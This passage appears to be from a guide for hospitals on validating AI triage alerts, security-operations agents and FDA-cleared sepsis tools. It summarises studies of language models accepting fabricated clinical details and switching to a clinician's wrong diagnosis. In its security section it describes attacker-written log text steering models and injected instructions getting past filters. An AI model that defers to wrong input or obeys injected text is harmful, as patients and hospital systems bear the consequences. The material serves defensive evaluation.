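$$\text{after the alert: } \frac{20}{980} \times 8 = \frac{8}{49} \;\;(14\%) \qquad \text{after the second check: } \frac{8}{49} \times 8 = \frac{64}{49} \;\;(57\%)$$

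The percentages come from dividing the real cases by the total, for example 64 ÷ (64 + 49).

Now suppose the second check uses the same falsified record and evaluates it in the same way. It then confirms every alert, whether or not the patient is ill. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so the chance that the alert is real stays at 14%, even though staff now see two results that agree. If someone is falsifying records in bulk, the chance is below 14%, because the falsified alerts add to the ordinary false ones.

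Partial copying also makes a check much less informative. A check that repeats the first verdict half the time and judges independently the other half confirms 90% of the real alerts and 55% of the false ones. Its likelihood ratio is 1.6, so confirmation raises the chance that an alert is real from 14% to only 21%.

Most pairs of checks in a hospital are probably only partly independent. Two models from different vendors may depend on the same gateway. A nurse and a score may both be wrong about a patient with chronic lung disease who always breathes fast, even if the nurse counted the breaths herself.

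A second check also rejects some real alerts, about 3 of the 16 in this example. The score had already missed 4 patients, so the two steps together miss about 7 of the 20. Of the 91 or so rejected alerts, 3.5% are real, higher than the 2% for the ward as a whole. A rejected alert should therefore lead to another set of observations fairly soon.

### Language models that accept invented findings

A hospital might ask a language model to do the second check by reading the notes and judging whether the alert makes sense. This only helps if the model questions what it reads. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested this by giving six language models 300 simulated patient descriptions. Each description contained one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. The researchers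 counted how often a model elaborated on the invented detail.

The models did so in 66% of cases on average. A prompt designed to reduce such errors lowered this to 44%. GPT-4o did best, and the prompt lowered its rate from 53% to 23%. Setting the models to give their most predictable answers made no significant difference.

Newer models do not necessarily do better. Respan, a software vendor, reports that GPT-5 had a rate of 65% on the same test in a 2026 follow-up in *npj Digital Medicine*.

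In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that does not exist. The models made clinically consequential errors in 26.7% of their answers to those 45 questions and 1.8% of their answers to the others.

A false vital sign is probably harder to catch than these inventions. A model could in principle detect that a laboratory test does not exist, but a breathing rate of 28 is plausible, and nothing in the text shows that it is wrong.

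The Omar group's later study, in *The Lancet Digital Health*, is closer to hospital practice because it used real discharge summaries, each with one fabricated recommendation added. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance, according to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a statement from Mount Sinai, which led the work. The size of the study is unclear because Mount Sinai reports more than a million prompts across nine models, while the viewpoint article *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* reports 3.4 million across 20.

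Software that looks for fabricated statements may not solve the problem either. *MedFabric* (2026) argues that published tests substantially overstate how well such detectors work. In existing datasets, people wrote the true statements and language models wrote the false ones, so a detector can tell them apart by style. Many tests also give the detector correct reference evidence to compare against. On a ward, that evidence exists only if someone gathers it, for instance by measuring the patient again. Comparing several models can help detect a poisoned model, but not a false record that they all read.

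### Models steered by a clinician's mistake

A clinician who asks a model for a second opinion can also introduce the error. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They ran eight language models in 21 configurations, 20 times per case under each condition. In one condition, the model read only the case and listed possible diagnoses and next steps. In another, it also received a clinician's list and was told to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

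The misleading version of the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis and proposed steps that an inexperienced doctor might take. Lopez and colleagues prepared 259 of these steps. Clinicians rated 13 as harmless, which left 246 for the analysis of harm.

Misleading input lowered the share of runs that included the correct diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. The share fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o and by almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro. Expert input raised the share by 20.4 points on average, but the expert's list contained the right answer, so some of that gain probably came from copying.

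The models also repeated dangerous advice. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 runs, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting, which makes the model reason for longer before it answers. Judging by the percentages, this category probably had only 27 steps, so small differences between models mean little.

Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs reduced the average share of potentially fatal steps that remained from 32.1% to 5.3% across all configurations, while retaining 73.1% of the helpful steps. But GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps in most of its runs. Asking the same model 20 times removes its occasional errors, but the runs are far from independent checks when they all use the same misleading list.

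Lopez and colleagues also had a simulated clinician argue with the models. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis if the model had chosen the right one. The table shows the share of runs in which the model switched to the clinician's diagnosis.

| Model | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong | Ratio |
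|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 1.0 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 80B, without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | about 4 |

The ratio is only a rough likelihood ratio for the model's agreement, because the two rates come from different runs. A clinician who argues GPT-4o into agreeing learns almost nothing about whether the argument was correct. Agreement from GPT-5 with reasoning is better evidence, but that model also rejected nearly three-quarters of the clinician's correct arguments.

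These were difficult diagnostic cases rather than triage alerts, and newer models have since come out. A medical student drafted the misleading steps and clinicians reviewed them, but GPT-4o also copied diagnoses from lists that real clinicians had written. When it received these lists for six other cases, the share of runs that matched at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

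For models that tend to agree with the clinician, Lopez and colleagues recommend asking for the model's opinion before giving it the clinician's. When GPT-5 without reasoning was told that the clinician was unsure, it recovered the correct diagnoses it had lost to misleading input. The same order makes sense for alerts, so a hospital that uses a second model to check them should leave the first model's score and verdict out of the second model's input.

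### Clinicians steered by an alert

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output even when available evidence contradicts it. The Nevada charge nurse may have shown this bias by insisting on fluids after Hart found the dialysis catheter.

To illustrate the effect of this bias, suppose a nurse who doesn't know about the alert would confirm 80% of the real cases and 10% of the false ones. Seeing the alert first makes her more likely to confirm both, so the rates rise to 90% and 40%. In the 1,000-patient example, she would then confirm 14 real alerts instead of 13, but 39 false ones instead of 10. The chance that a confirmed alert is real would fall from 57% to 27%.

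A hospital can measure the effect among its own staff. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study mostly of nurses, describes a design it could adapt. The researchers used ChatGPT to draft fictional patient descriptions with diagnoses and recommendations, some deliberately wrong. They compared the diagnoses with a textbook, and a physician finalised the correct answers. A hospital could give some staff the descriptions alone and others the same descriptions with a wrong recommendation. The effect of the advice is the difference in how often the two groups choose the wrong answer. Some recommendations should be correct, because otherwise staff who reject everything would look immune to the bias.

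The physician in the pilot judged diagnoses that ChatGPT had already proposed, so her review could have been biased in the same way. Having a physician write down a diagnosis before seeing the draft would be safer. A written test also leaves out the pressure of a busy shift and the chance to examine the patient, so its result is only a rough guide to behaviour on the ward.

Explanations might make automation bias worse. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption* argues that readers treat fluent medical language as a sign that a claim is reliable. If so, a well-written explanation could make an alert more persuasive without making it more accurate.

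### Whether to wait for a human check

Some hospitals require a nurse or doctor to confirm an alert before anyone calls the rapid response team, while others let the alert call the team directly. Confirmation protects the team's time but adds a step that can fail. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* observes that most failures to rescue ward patients arise in monitoring them, recognising the problem or calling the team, and that all of these depend on bedside staff raising the alarm. Industries that need very high reliability add a second route so that one failure does not stop the whole system, and an automatic call gives the ward a second route to the team.

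Staff often do not carry out optional checks. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a non-randomised trial from 2026, staff could decide whether to reassess a patient after an alert. They reassessed or treated only 48.4% of 2,906 such patients within 24 hours. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the patients they reassessed or treated and 2.07% of the rest, but the comparison is weak because the staff's response determined the groups. A patient whose heart stopped before anyone responded could be counted in the second group, which would make responding look more effective than it was.

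The evidence for direct activation includes a study by Nahass and colleagues (2026, *NEJM AI*), who evaluated the Epic Deterioration Index at 11 hospitals in New Jersey. The index recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. When a patient reached the highest-risk category, the software automatically notified the rapid response team. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the hospitals, reported the results for 23,132 high-risk patients in a statement. After the hospitals introduced the system, the share of high-risk hospital stays with a team activation rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

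Becker's Hospital Review reported in 2024 that a committee at the health system prepared by checking how often the alerts fired and whether they fired for the right patients, then adjusted the system because it was too sensitive. Scores of 60 or more became red alerts, and the committee favoured sending alerts to the rapid response team rather than to the bedside nurse or attending doctor.

If the new system caused the whole fall in deaths, it saved about one life for every 22 high-risk patients, which would be a very large benefit. But the study compared death rates before and after the system was introduced, and other things could have changed too. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures and by 18% after risk adjustment, so differences between the patients seem to explain part of the fall. Becker's also reported that the hospitals were still moving to Epic's record software and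 were due to finish in October 2024. If training led nurses to record vital signs more often, more mildly ill patients might have reached the high-risk category, which would lower its death rate without saving anyone. Risk adjustment may not fully correct for this.

The automatic calls alone are also unlikely to explain the whole fall in deaths. For every 100 high-risk stays, about 12 more had a team activation and between 4 and 5 fewer ended in death. For them to do so, more than a third of the extra activations would have had to save a life, unless the system also brought the team sooner to patients who would have had a call anyway. Nahass and colleagues credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic notifications. Cheng En Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*,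 likewise describes an association, and rates the evidence as "Good", the second level on the publication's scale.

Older studies point in the same direction. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, evaluated software that relayed abnormal vital signs to the response team on two clinical ward areas of a British hospital. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score* also found faster team activation and a lower risk of death after a hospital automated its calls. But these were also before-and-after comparisons, so they could share the same bias, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three studies with different designs would be.

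A regression discontinuity design could separate the effect of an alert from other changes more convincingly. It compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, who should be nearly alike except that only the first group triggers an alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* applied this design to the same Epic index in four units of one hospital, but its alerts started a joint review by nurses and physicians, so it did not test direct activation. To test direct activation, a study would have to compare automatic calls with prompt human checks and give both groups the same training. The New Jersey results do not include that comparison or cover falsified alerts.

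Direct activation keeps a human check, because the team still examines the patient on arrival, before anyone starts treatment. A hospital can therefore let an alert call the team without letting it trigger fluids or antibiotics. That rule would have prevented the worst part of the Nevada case.

The team may not be able to cope with a call for every alert. In the 1,000-patient example, direct activation sends it to 114 patients, 16 of whom are deteriorating. Checking each alert independently first reduces the number to about 23 patients but misses 3 of the 16 who are deteriorating. One sensible compromise is to call the team directly for the highest scores and have the bedside nurse check the others first. The hospital should also decide in advance when to switch to bedside checks for every alert, because a fault or an intruder at a shared gateway could trigger dozens of calls at once and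 draw the team away from a real emergency.

A central team that reviews alerts remotely can also reduce the number of calls. But if it only reads the patient's record, it cannot catch a false value in it, so its staff need to speak to someone who can see the patient.

### Checks that use a different source

The quickest independent check is to see whether the patient is alert, breathing comfortably and able to speak in full sentences. A patient in the early stages of sepsis may still look well, so the nurse should also repeat the measurement that triggered the alert. The table gives examples for different kinds of alert.

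| Trigger | Check that repeats the same data | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| High breathing rate | Rereading the chart | Count the patient's breaths for a full minute |
| Dangerous heart rhythm | Looking at another screen on the same monitoring network | Feel the pulse and attach a separate monitor |
| Abnormal blood result | Opening the result in another program | Take a fresh sample, match its label to the patient's wristband and use another analyser |
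| Suspicious scan | Running a second model on the archived file | Compare the file with the original on the scanner, or repeat the scan if the radiation and delay are acceptable |
| Urgent referral letter | Asking another language model to read it | Phone the clinic on a number from the hospital's own directory |

Repeating a blood test can take an hour, and some patients cannot wait that long. If the patient looks seriously ill, the team should treat what it finds at the bedside while the laboratory tests the new sample. If the patient looks well and the new reading is normal, the nurse should keep both readings in the record, because the difference may help an engineer find a loose sensor or the security team find an altered feed.

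Hospitals can also design the alert screen to encourage independent checks. The screen could first show only a request to see the patient in bed 12 and enter a fresh set of vital signs, and show the score and its explanation afterwards. The nurse could record what they checked in a separate field, with choices such as "examined patient", "repeated measurement" and "read chart only". If the nurse selected only "read chart only", the alert would stay unconfirmed.

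## Limiting what a security triage model may do on its own

A nurse who doubts an alert can check the patient, but a security analyst who doubts a warning about an intruder can only check more computer records, parts of which outsiders may have written. Responding to the warning can also do harm, because a common way to stop an intruder is to disconnect something.

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and network for intruders. Its software collects logs, which are records of events such as logins and connections, and raises a warning when they match a rule. Tier 1 analysts close the harmless warnings and escalate the rest to tier 2 analysts, who investigate them. Tier 3 analysts take the cases that tier 2 cannot resolve and search for threats that no rule has detected.

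Much of a tier 1 analyst's work is moving details from one tool to another. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026) describes how researchers worked as entry-level analysts in a university security operations center and built an agent, a language model that can operate other software, to help with this. For one warning, the agent searched the network logs, looked up the reputation of an outside website, traced the connection to a device and its owner, and wrote a report with recommendations. An agent chooses its next search based on what it has found, whereas older sorting programs follow the same steps for every warning.

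A false escalation happens when the model passes on a harmless warning as a likely attack. An analyst who receives one spends a few minutes checking it, but software that can isolate a computer from the network acts on it before anyone has looked.

### What isolation can interrupt

Isolating the wrong computer from a hospital's network can stop heart rhythms from reaching the nurses' station, delay laboratory results or prevent doctors from ordering medicines. *Clinical-Protocol-Aware Cyber Resilience for Connected Clinical Technologies Under AI-Enabled Adversarial Conditions* (Patel, Kannathasan and colleagues, 2026) warns that abrupt isolation is especially risky during a procedure.

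Isolating a system can disrupt care even when that system is nowhere near a patient. Patel and colleagues cite a 2021 incident at Elekta in which the loss of a cloud-based cancer information system interrupted radiotherapy at several organisations, although nobody had compromised the treatment machines. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025) lists diverted ambulances, postponed operations and manual workarounds for infusion and ventilation among the effects of disrupted hospital systems. These examples concern disruption in general rather than mistaken isolation, but a ward would lose the same service if a system were isolated by mistake.

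Patel and colleagues also simulated a response that isolates compromised devices in order of clinical importance. They score each device by multiplying its clinical relevance, how much treatment protocols depend on it, its potential to affect patients directly and its overall criticality. The score identifies the devices through which an attack could do the most clinical harm, but disconnecting those devices also tends to interrupt the most care. The simulation does not include the effects of that interruption, and Patel and colleagues say their ranking is not a rule for real wards.

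### How often models escalate harmless warnings

In *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models at the universities of Gloucestershire and Chester. They used 178 warnings from a small laboratory network, 104 caused by simulated attacks and 74 by harmless activity. They gave the models each warning without the surrounding logs, and the models classified between 10.8% and 90.5% of the harmless warnings as attacks.

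A linear support vector machine, a much simpler program, had a rate of 13.5% and found 89% of the attacks. It had the advantage of training on labelled warnings from the same laboratory, but a hospital with good records of past warnings could give a simple program a similar advantage.

Most of the language models also exaggerated urgency. GPT-4o mini gave 117 of the 136 low-priority warnings a higher priority. The "correct" priority was the severity level assigned by the detection software, so some of these disagreements may not be errors.

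*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested Amazon Web Services' own agent, which could search for evidence, on 794 simulated cloud incidents. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) replayed 1,247 warnings from a recorded test network to compare several ways of organising an agent's work. The table shows selected results. Some of the counts for Tsegai and colleagues were calculated from their published rates.

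| Test | System | Harmless warnings called attacks | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rieger and colleagues | Olmo 3 | 67 of 74 (90.5%) | 4 of 104 (4%) |
| Rieger and colleagues | GPT-4.5 Preview | 25 of 74 (33.8%) | 7 of 104 (7%) |
| Rieger and colleagues | DeepSeek-Reasoner | 8 of 74 (10.8%) | 46 of 104 (44%) |
| Begimher and colleagues | Amazon's agent | 85 of 319 (26.6%) | 14 of 475 (3%) |
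| Tsegai and colleagues | Agent that decides in one pass | 1 of 1,022 (0.1%) | 91 of 225 (40%) |
| Tsegai and colleagues | Agent that reviews its own decision | 65 of 1,022 (6.4%) | 115 of 225 (51%) |
| Tsegai and colleagues | AIDA, with a separate challenger and judge | 12 of 1,022 (1.2%) | 7 of 225 (3%) |

The rates differ so much partly because the harmless warnings were of different kinds. Most of those in the replayed network came from routine events such as successful mail logins. Amazon's team built its harmless cases to look suspicious, for example by using legitimate administrative work that resembles an attack. The team reports that human analysts wrongly accept 20% to 30% of harmless cases, which is about the same as its agent's rate.

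Newer models may do better. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 misclassified 4 of 50 harmless warnings as attacks on one public dataset, and GPT-5 misclassified none of 30 on another. The models may have been trained on public datasets like these. None of these tests used a hospital network, so a hospital still has to measure the false alert rate on its own warnings.

Asking an agent to check its own work can increase false escalations. In Tsegai and colleagues' test, the agent escalated 65 harmless warnings with self-review, up from 8 without it. The agent reversed 95 decisions, 74 of them without retrieving any new record, and most of the reversals were wrong.

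AIDA uses three models. The first proposes a decision, the second challenges it without access to the first one's reasoning, and the third makes the final decision. Escalation requires concrete evidence of malicious activity. In one case, the first model classified seven logins to a mail account within three minutes as an attack, with 95% confidence. The second found that no login had failed and none came from outside the network, the pattern a mail program produces when it reconnects. The third model closed the warning. It overturned 31 proposed escalations in this way, all correctly.

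But the three models share retrieved records. When Tsegai and colleagues tested AIDA on another recorded network, it missed one attack because all three models reached the same wrong result from the same incomplete evidence.

### How much time an agent saves

Rieger and colleagues' models took between 2 and 86 seconds per warning, but the study did not measure how much analyst time this saved. Banstola and colleagues measured time savings on eight real tickets. Two of the researchers divided up the tickets and worked through each one twice, once by hand and once with the agent. They report an average saving of about 40%. The times they list add up to 105 minutes by hand and 68 with the agent, a saving of 36%.

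The time saved depended heavily on which method the researchers used first. The agent saved 56% on the four tickets they first worked through by hand, but only 4% on the four where they used the agent first, because whichever method came second benefited from what they already knew. On first attempts alone, they averaged 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the agent, but on different tickets. The researchers had also built the tool they were testing, and they reported no false-escalation rate. A saving of around a third on routine tickets is plausible, but eight tickets are too few to establish it.

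### Logs that contain outsiders' text

Attackers write some of the evidence that a security model reads. Logs record whatever username a person enters when trying to log in and whatever web address they request. A language model receives this text in the same stream as its instructions, as it does with patients' messages and referral letters.

Researchers have mostly studied whether such text can hide an attack. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) found that a language model wrongly dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks it reviewed, and more when the attacker's text offered an innocent explanation. There is less evidence on text that makes harmless activity look like an attack.

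One of Banstola and colleagues' tickets shows that this can happen by accident. A rule had flagged a request to a web server as a possible attack on its database. The agent relied on the matching rule and the sender's poor reputation, called the request malicious and recommended isolating the host. An analyst then told it to examine the traffic itself. The request was for an image whose file name contained the word "Reverse", which had triggered the rule, and the agent concluded that the alert was probably a false alarm. If software had carried out the first recommendation automatically, it would have taken a computer offline because of a file name. Someone who wanted to disrupt a hospital could try to cause the same mistake on purpose.

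Filters reduce this risk but don't remove it. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a filter that raised the share of injected instructions caught from 25% to 94.5% on the researchers' own test set. About one in 18 still got through, so a hospital also has to limit what the model can do when the filter misses one.

### Deciding who may take each action

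In *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), the agent may take reversible measures after an automatic check, but a person must approve irreversible changes to the network. A hospital also needs to consider what care a response would interrupt. Staff can reconnect a patient monitor in seconds, but a cardiac arrest that goes unnoticed in the meantime can cause irreversible harm.

The SOC can start by listing every action the model's account could technically perform. For each action, security staff estimate how long it would take to undo, and clinical staff identify what care it would stop. The table shows a possible division of these actions for a hypothetical hospital.

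| Response | Time to undo | Care it could interrupt | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search more logs, save evidence, raise a ticket's priority | Nothing to undo | None | Model |
| Isolate an office computer with no clinical use for up to an hour | Minutes | None | Model, which notifies an analyst at once |
| Block an outside address | Minutes | None, if no clinical supplier uses it | Analyst, after checking the supplier list |
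| Erase and reinstall an office computer | Lost files may be unrecoverable | None | Analyst |
| Disable a doctor's or nurse's account | Minutes | Medication orders, access to records | Analyst and clinical lead |
| Isolate a ward computer, monitor gateway or laboratory server | Minutes to hours | Monitoring, results, treatment | Analyst and clinical lead |

Switching off a clinical triage model belongs with the actions in the last two rows of the table. So does any action on a device the hospital cannot identify, because an unlabelled network address may belong to an infusion pump.

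Separate software and the permissions of the model's account have to enforce this division, because text in a log can override an instruction in the model's prompt not to isolate ward computers. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation*, the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions. Other software turns the choice into a command and checks each detail before sending it. In live tests, this stopped errors in choosing the target and drift from the intended action. A hospital could also check the target against its own list of clinical devices.

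The clinical lead decides whether the ward can manage without the device and what will replace it, such as a portable monitor, paper drug charts or results by telephone. They do not have to judge whether the attack is real. *SEAL-DT* (2026) sets similar conditions in a simulated case of a patient monitor that starts sending data to an unfamiliar destination. The software may isolate the monitor only if someone has authorised the request and either the device is non-essential or an approved backup keeps essential monitoring running.

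Waiting for agreement is dangerous when the attack is real, because the intruder may reach other systems. The hospital can shorten the wait by naming a clinical lead for every shift and agreeing in advance which wards have backups ready. It can also prepare narrower measures, such as blocking a monitor gateway's internet connections while leaving its link to the nurses' station open. The hospital should decide beforehand who may act, and after how many minutes, if an attack is already spreading and the clinical lead does not answer.

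### An example with 2,000 warnings a day

Suppose a hospital's SOC receives 2,000 warnings a day, nearly all of them harmless. A model that wrongly escalates 1% of them, close to AIDA's measured rate of 1.2%, would produce 20 false escalations a day. At the rate of Amazon's agent, the total would be more than 500 a day. If 0.01% of the warnings came from real attacks, as at the large operation described earlier, the SOC would receive one real warning every five days. Over the same period, a model with the 1% rate would produce 100 false escalations.

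Suppose also that 12 of the 20 would lead to isolating an office computer, 5 to an action that needs an analyst's approval, and 3 to isolating a clinical system. An analyst spends ten minutes on each and rejects 75% of the false ones, the middle of the range that Begimher and colleagues give for human analysts.

| Rule | Clinical systems wrongly isolated | Other wrongful actions | Work for staff |
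|---|---|---|---|
| The model acts on every escalation | 3 a day | 17 a day | Finding and reversing 20 mistakes a day |
| An analyst approves every action | About 5 a week | About 4 a day | 20 reviews, or 3 hours 20 minutes a day |
| The hospital divides the decisions as above | At most about 5 a week, with replacements ready | About 13 a day, 12 of them office computers | The same 20 reviews, 12 of them after the isolation, and about 5 calls a week to a clinical lead |

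Requiring an analyst's approval prevents most of the clinical interruptions. Requiring clinical agreement as well may prevent a few more, but it mainly makes the remaining ones safer. Letting the model isolate office computers on its own causes about nine more wrongful isolations a day than requiring approval for each, but it also lets the hospital respond immediately when a real attack starts on an office computer overnight. A hospital with analysts on duty all night may not think the faster response is worth the extra isolations.

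The 75% figure is probably optimistic if the analyst reads only the model's report, for the same reason that rereading a chart is a poor check on a deterioration alert.

The daily average also doesn't show bursts. In Tsegai and colleagues' sample, a single rule about mail logins produced 433 of the 1,022 harmless warnings. If a software update made every ward computer set off the same rule, a model allowed to isolate them could disconnect them all within minutes. The hospital should therefore limit how many devices the model can isolate in an hour. Reaching that limit should immediately page the senior analyst on call, because a real attack can also affect many computers at once.

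## Reading what regulators and certifiers have checked

Before testing a triage model, a hospital can find out what outsiders have already checked. It should ask the vendor for the product's exact name and version and for the regulator's file number. If there is no number, the vendor should explain in writing why the product does not need one. The hospital can use the number to find public documents, which are often more informative than the vendor's announcement and sometimes less favorable to the product.

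### When triage software is a medical device in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that helps to diagnose, treat or prevent disease as a medical device. Congress exempted some decision support software in 2016, and FDA explains the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software for health professionals is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions:

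1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports the professional's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
4. The professional can review the basis for a recommendation independently and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

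Routine alerts, such as reminders about preventive care, can meet all four conditions. Alerts for urgent decisions fail the fourth, because FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time for an independent review. FDA also notes that urgency makes automation bias worse. The table shows how FDA classifies some common functions.

| Function | FDA's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis or stroke alert based on the patient's record | Device | Specific diagnosis, urgent decision |
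| Deterioration alert based on hourly pulse and oxygen readings | Device | Repeated readings form a pattern, urgent decision |
| Software that finds abnormalities in a scan | Device | Analyses an image |
| Warning that two prescribed drugs interact | Exempt if the doctor can review the basis | Matches the record to published information |
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | Single recommendation, no urgency |
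| The same risk for the next 24 hours | Device | Urgent decision |

The fifth row reflects a change in the January 2026 revision. FDA now does not enforce the device rules against software that offers only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This makes little difference to triage models, because their purpose is to tell staff what is urgent, and urgent uses fail the fourth condition. That remained true after FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January to remove a reference to urgency from its explanation of the third condition.

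None of the conditions depends on machine learning, so a points table that automatically alerts a rapid-response team also seems to be a device. Language models that sort patients' messages are harder to classify. One that flags possible heart attacks resembles the sepsis alert in the table, while one that separates appointment requests from billing questions does not. Software that sorts warnings about network intruders falls outside these rules because it does not diagnose or treat anyone.

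The guidance is not binding, and a vendor may interpret the law differently. A hospital therefore cannot assume that FDA has reviewed a product just because the guidance describes that kind of product as a device.

### The evidence behind the TREWS clearance

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis model that the company Bayesian Health sells. The FDA cleared the model's sepsis flag on 30 April 2026, and Bayesian Health (2026) announced the clearance on 12 May. The clearance covers only the flag, which is one module of a larger platform, so a hospital that is offered other modules should ask about the regulatory status of each.

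FDA reviewed TREWS through its 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The comparison product was the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which makes a single prediction for a patient whose doctor suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. TREWS repeatedly checks adult patients using 115 items from their records, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. FDA accepted that these differences raised no new kinds of safety question.

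FDA (2026) published the clearance letter together with Bayesian Health's ten-page summary of the evidence. The main study covered 7,732 hospital encounters (emergency visits or admissions) by 7,298 patients at four hospitals. A computer first ruled out encounters with no sign of infection and related organ damage. Physicians reviewed the rest to decide who had developed sepsis and when, and checked a sample of those the computer had ruled out. By comparison, the ImmunoScore's clinical validation covered 746 patients at three hospitals, according to Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*.

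TREWS flagged 185 of the 233 sepsis encounters within 24 hours of onset, a sensitivity of 79.4%. It raised no flag in 6,715 of the 7,499 encounters without sepsis, a specificity of 89.5%. A flag could count as correct even if it came after onset, so the 79.4% does not measure early warning. The summary does not include how many hours of warning the staff received.

Of the study's 1,895 flags, 221 (11.7%) were true. Every 100 emergency visits or admissions would produce about 25 flags, 3 of them true. Some of the false flags were for patients who did have sepsis, but at another time in their stay.

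Counting encounters instead of flags gives 185 true positives and 784 false positives, a PPV of about 19%. Buyers need to know whether a vendor's PPV is per encounter or per flag. The 14.5% that Tuttle and colleagues measured for Epic's second sepsis model comes from a patient-level analysis, so it is more comparable to the 19% than to the flag-level 11.7%. Even so, comparing the 14.5% with the 19% cannot show which product is better, because the studies used different hospitals and different ways of deciding whether an alert was correct.

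TREWS also missed one of the study's targets. Before the study, Bayesian Health had specified that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval should exceed 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. The lower end was 88.8% for specificity but 74.2% for sensitivity, and even the central estimate for sensitivity was below 80%. With 233 septic encounters, TREWS would have needed a sensitivity of about 85% to pass, or roughly 13 more correct detections. FDA cleared it on the "totality" of its performance, including the results for individual flags. That may be a reasonable judgement for a tool that screens everyone, but a buyer who hears only that FDA cleared TREWS would not know that FDA did so despite a missed target.

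The study found no statistically significant differences by race, gender, age or ethnicity, but this is weak reassurance about small groups. If a group had 30 septic encounters, the sensitivity estimate for that group would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

Press reports described stronger evidence than the FDA summary does. Medical Device Network reported that TREWS was cleared on the basis of a study in *Nature Medicine* that found a sensitivity of 82%. The FDA summary does not mention that study and describes a much smaller one. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* explains that the *Nature Medicine* study, from 2022, covered more than 764,000 encounters at five hospitals and found that patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on the alerts. That figure depends on how staff responded, and whatever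 delayed a response may also have affected the patient's chance of survival. HealthDay (2026) reported that the tool had "reduced deaths by nearly 20%" and that FDA had approved it. The FDA summary contains no results on deaths, and FDA cleared the tool through a different process from approval, which it generally reserves for the highest-risk devices.

A buyer should also compare the cleared use with the planned one. Bayesian Health has not validated TREWS for children, patients in labour or maternity units, patients who had surgery in the past 90 minutes, or trauma patients who are not yet stable. Under the indications for use, the flag also should not be the sole basis for deciding whether a patient has sepsis. A hospital protocol that requires fluids as soon as a flag appears, as in the Nevada case, would go against that instruction.

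### What FDA reviews about security and updates

Since 2023, US law has required makers of internet-connected medical devices to give FDA a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses, maintain processes that keep the device secure, and supply a list of its software components. FDA's cybersecurity guidance also recommends threat modelling and penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the system. These measures make it harder for an intruder to reach the model or its settings, but they offer much less protection against someone with a valid login entering a false breathing rate in the record.

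Bayesian Health submitted a cybersecurity risk analysis and test results for TREWS. It also altered the model's inputs to simulate ordinary variation in measurements, and removed some to see how missing data affected the scores. These simulations are relevant to technical faults, but the summary gives no figures for them. The summary does not mention any test in which someone chose false values to mislead the model, as Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues did with diagnosis codes.

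In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, FDA listed data poisoning and inputs designed to fool a model among the threats manufacturers should consider. A draft recommendation is much weaker than a requirement to run a specific test, so a hospital should ask the vendor which of these threats it tested for and what it found.

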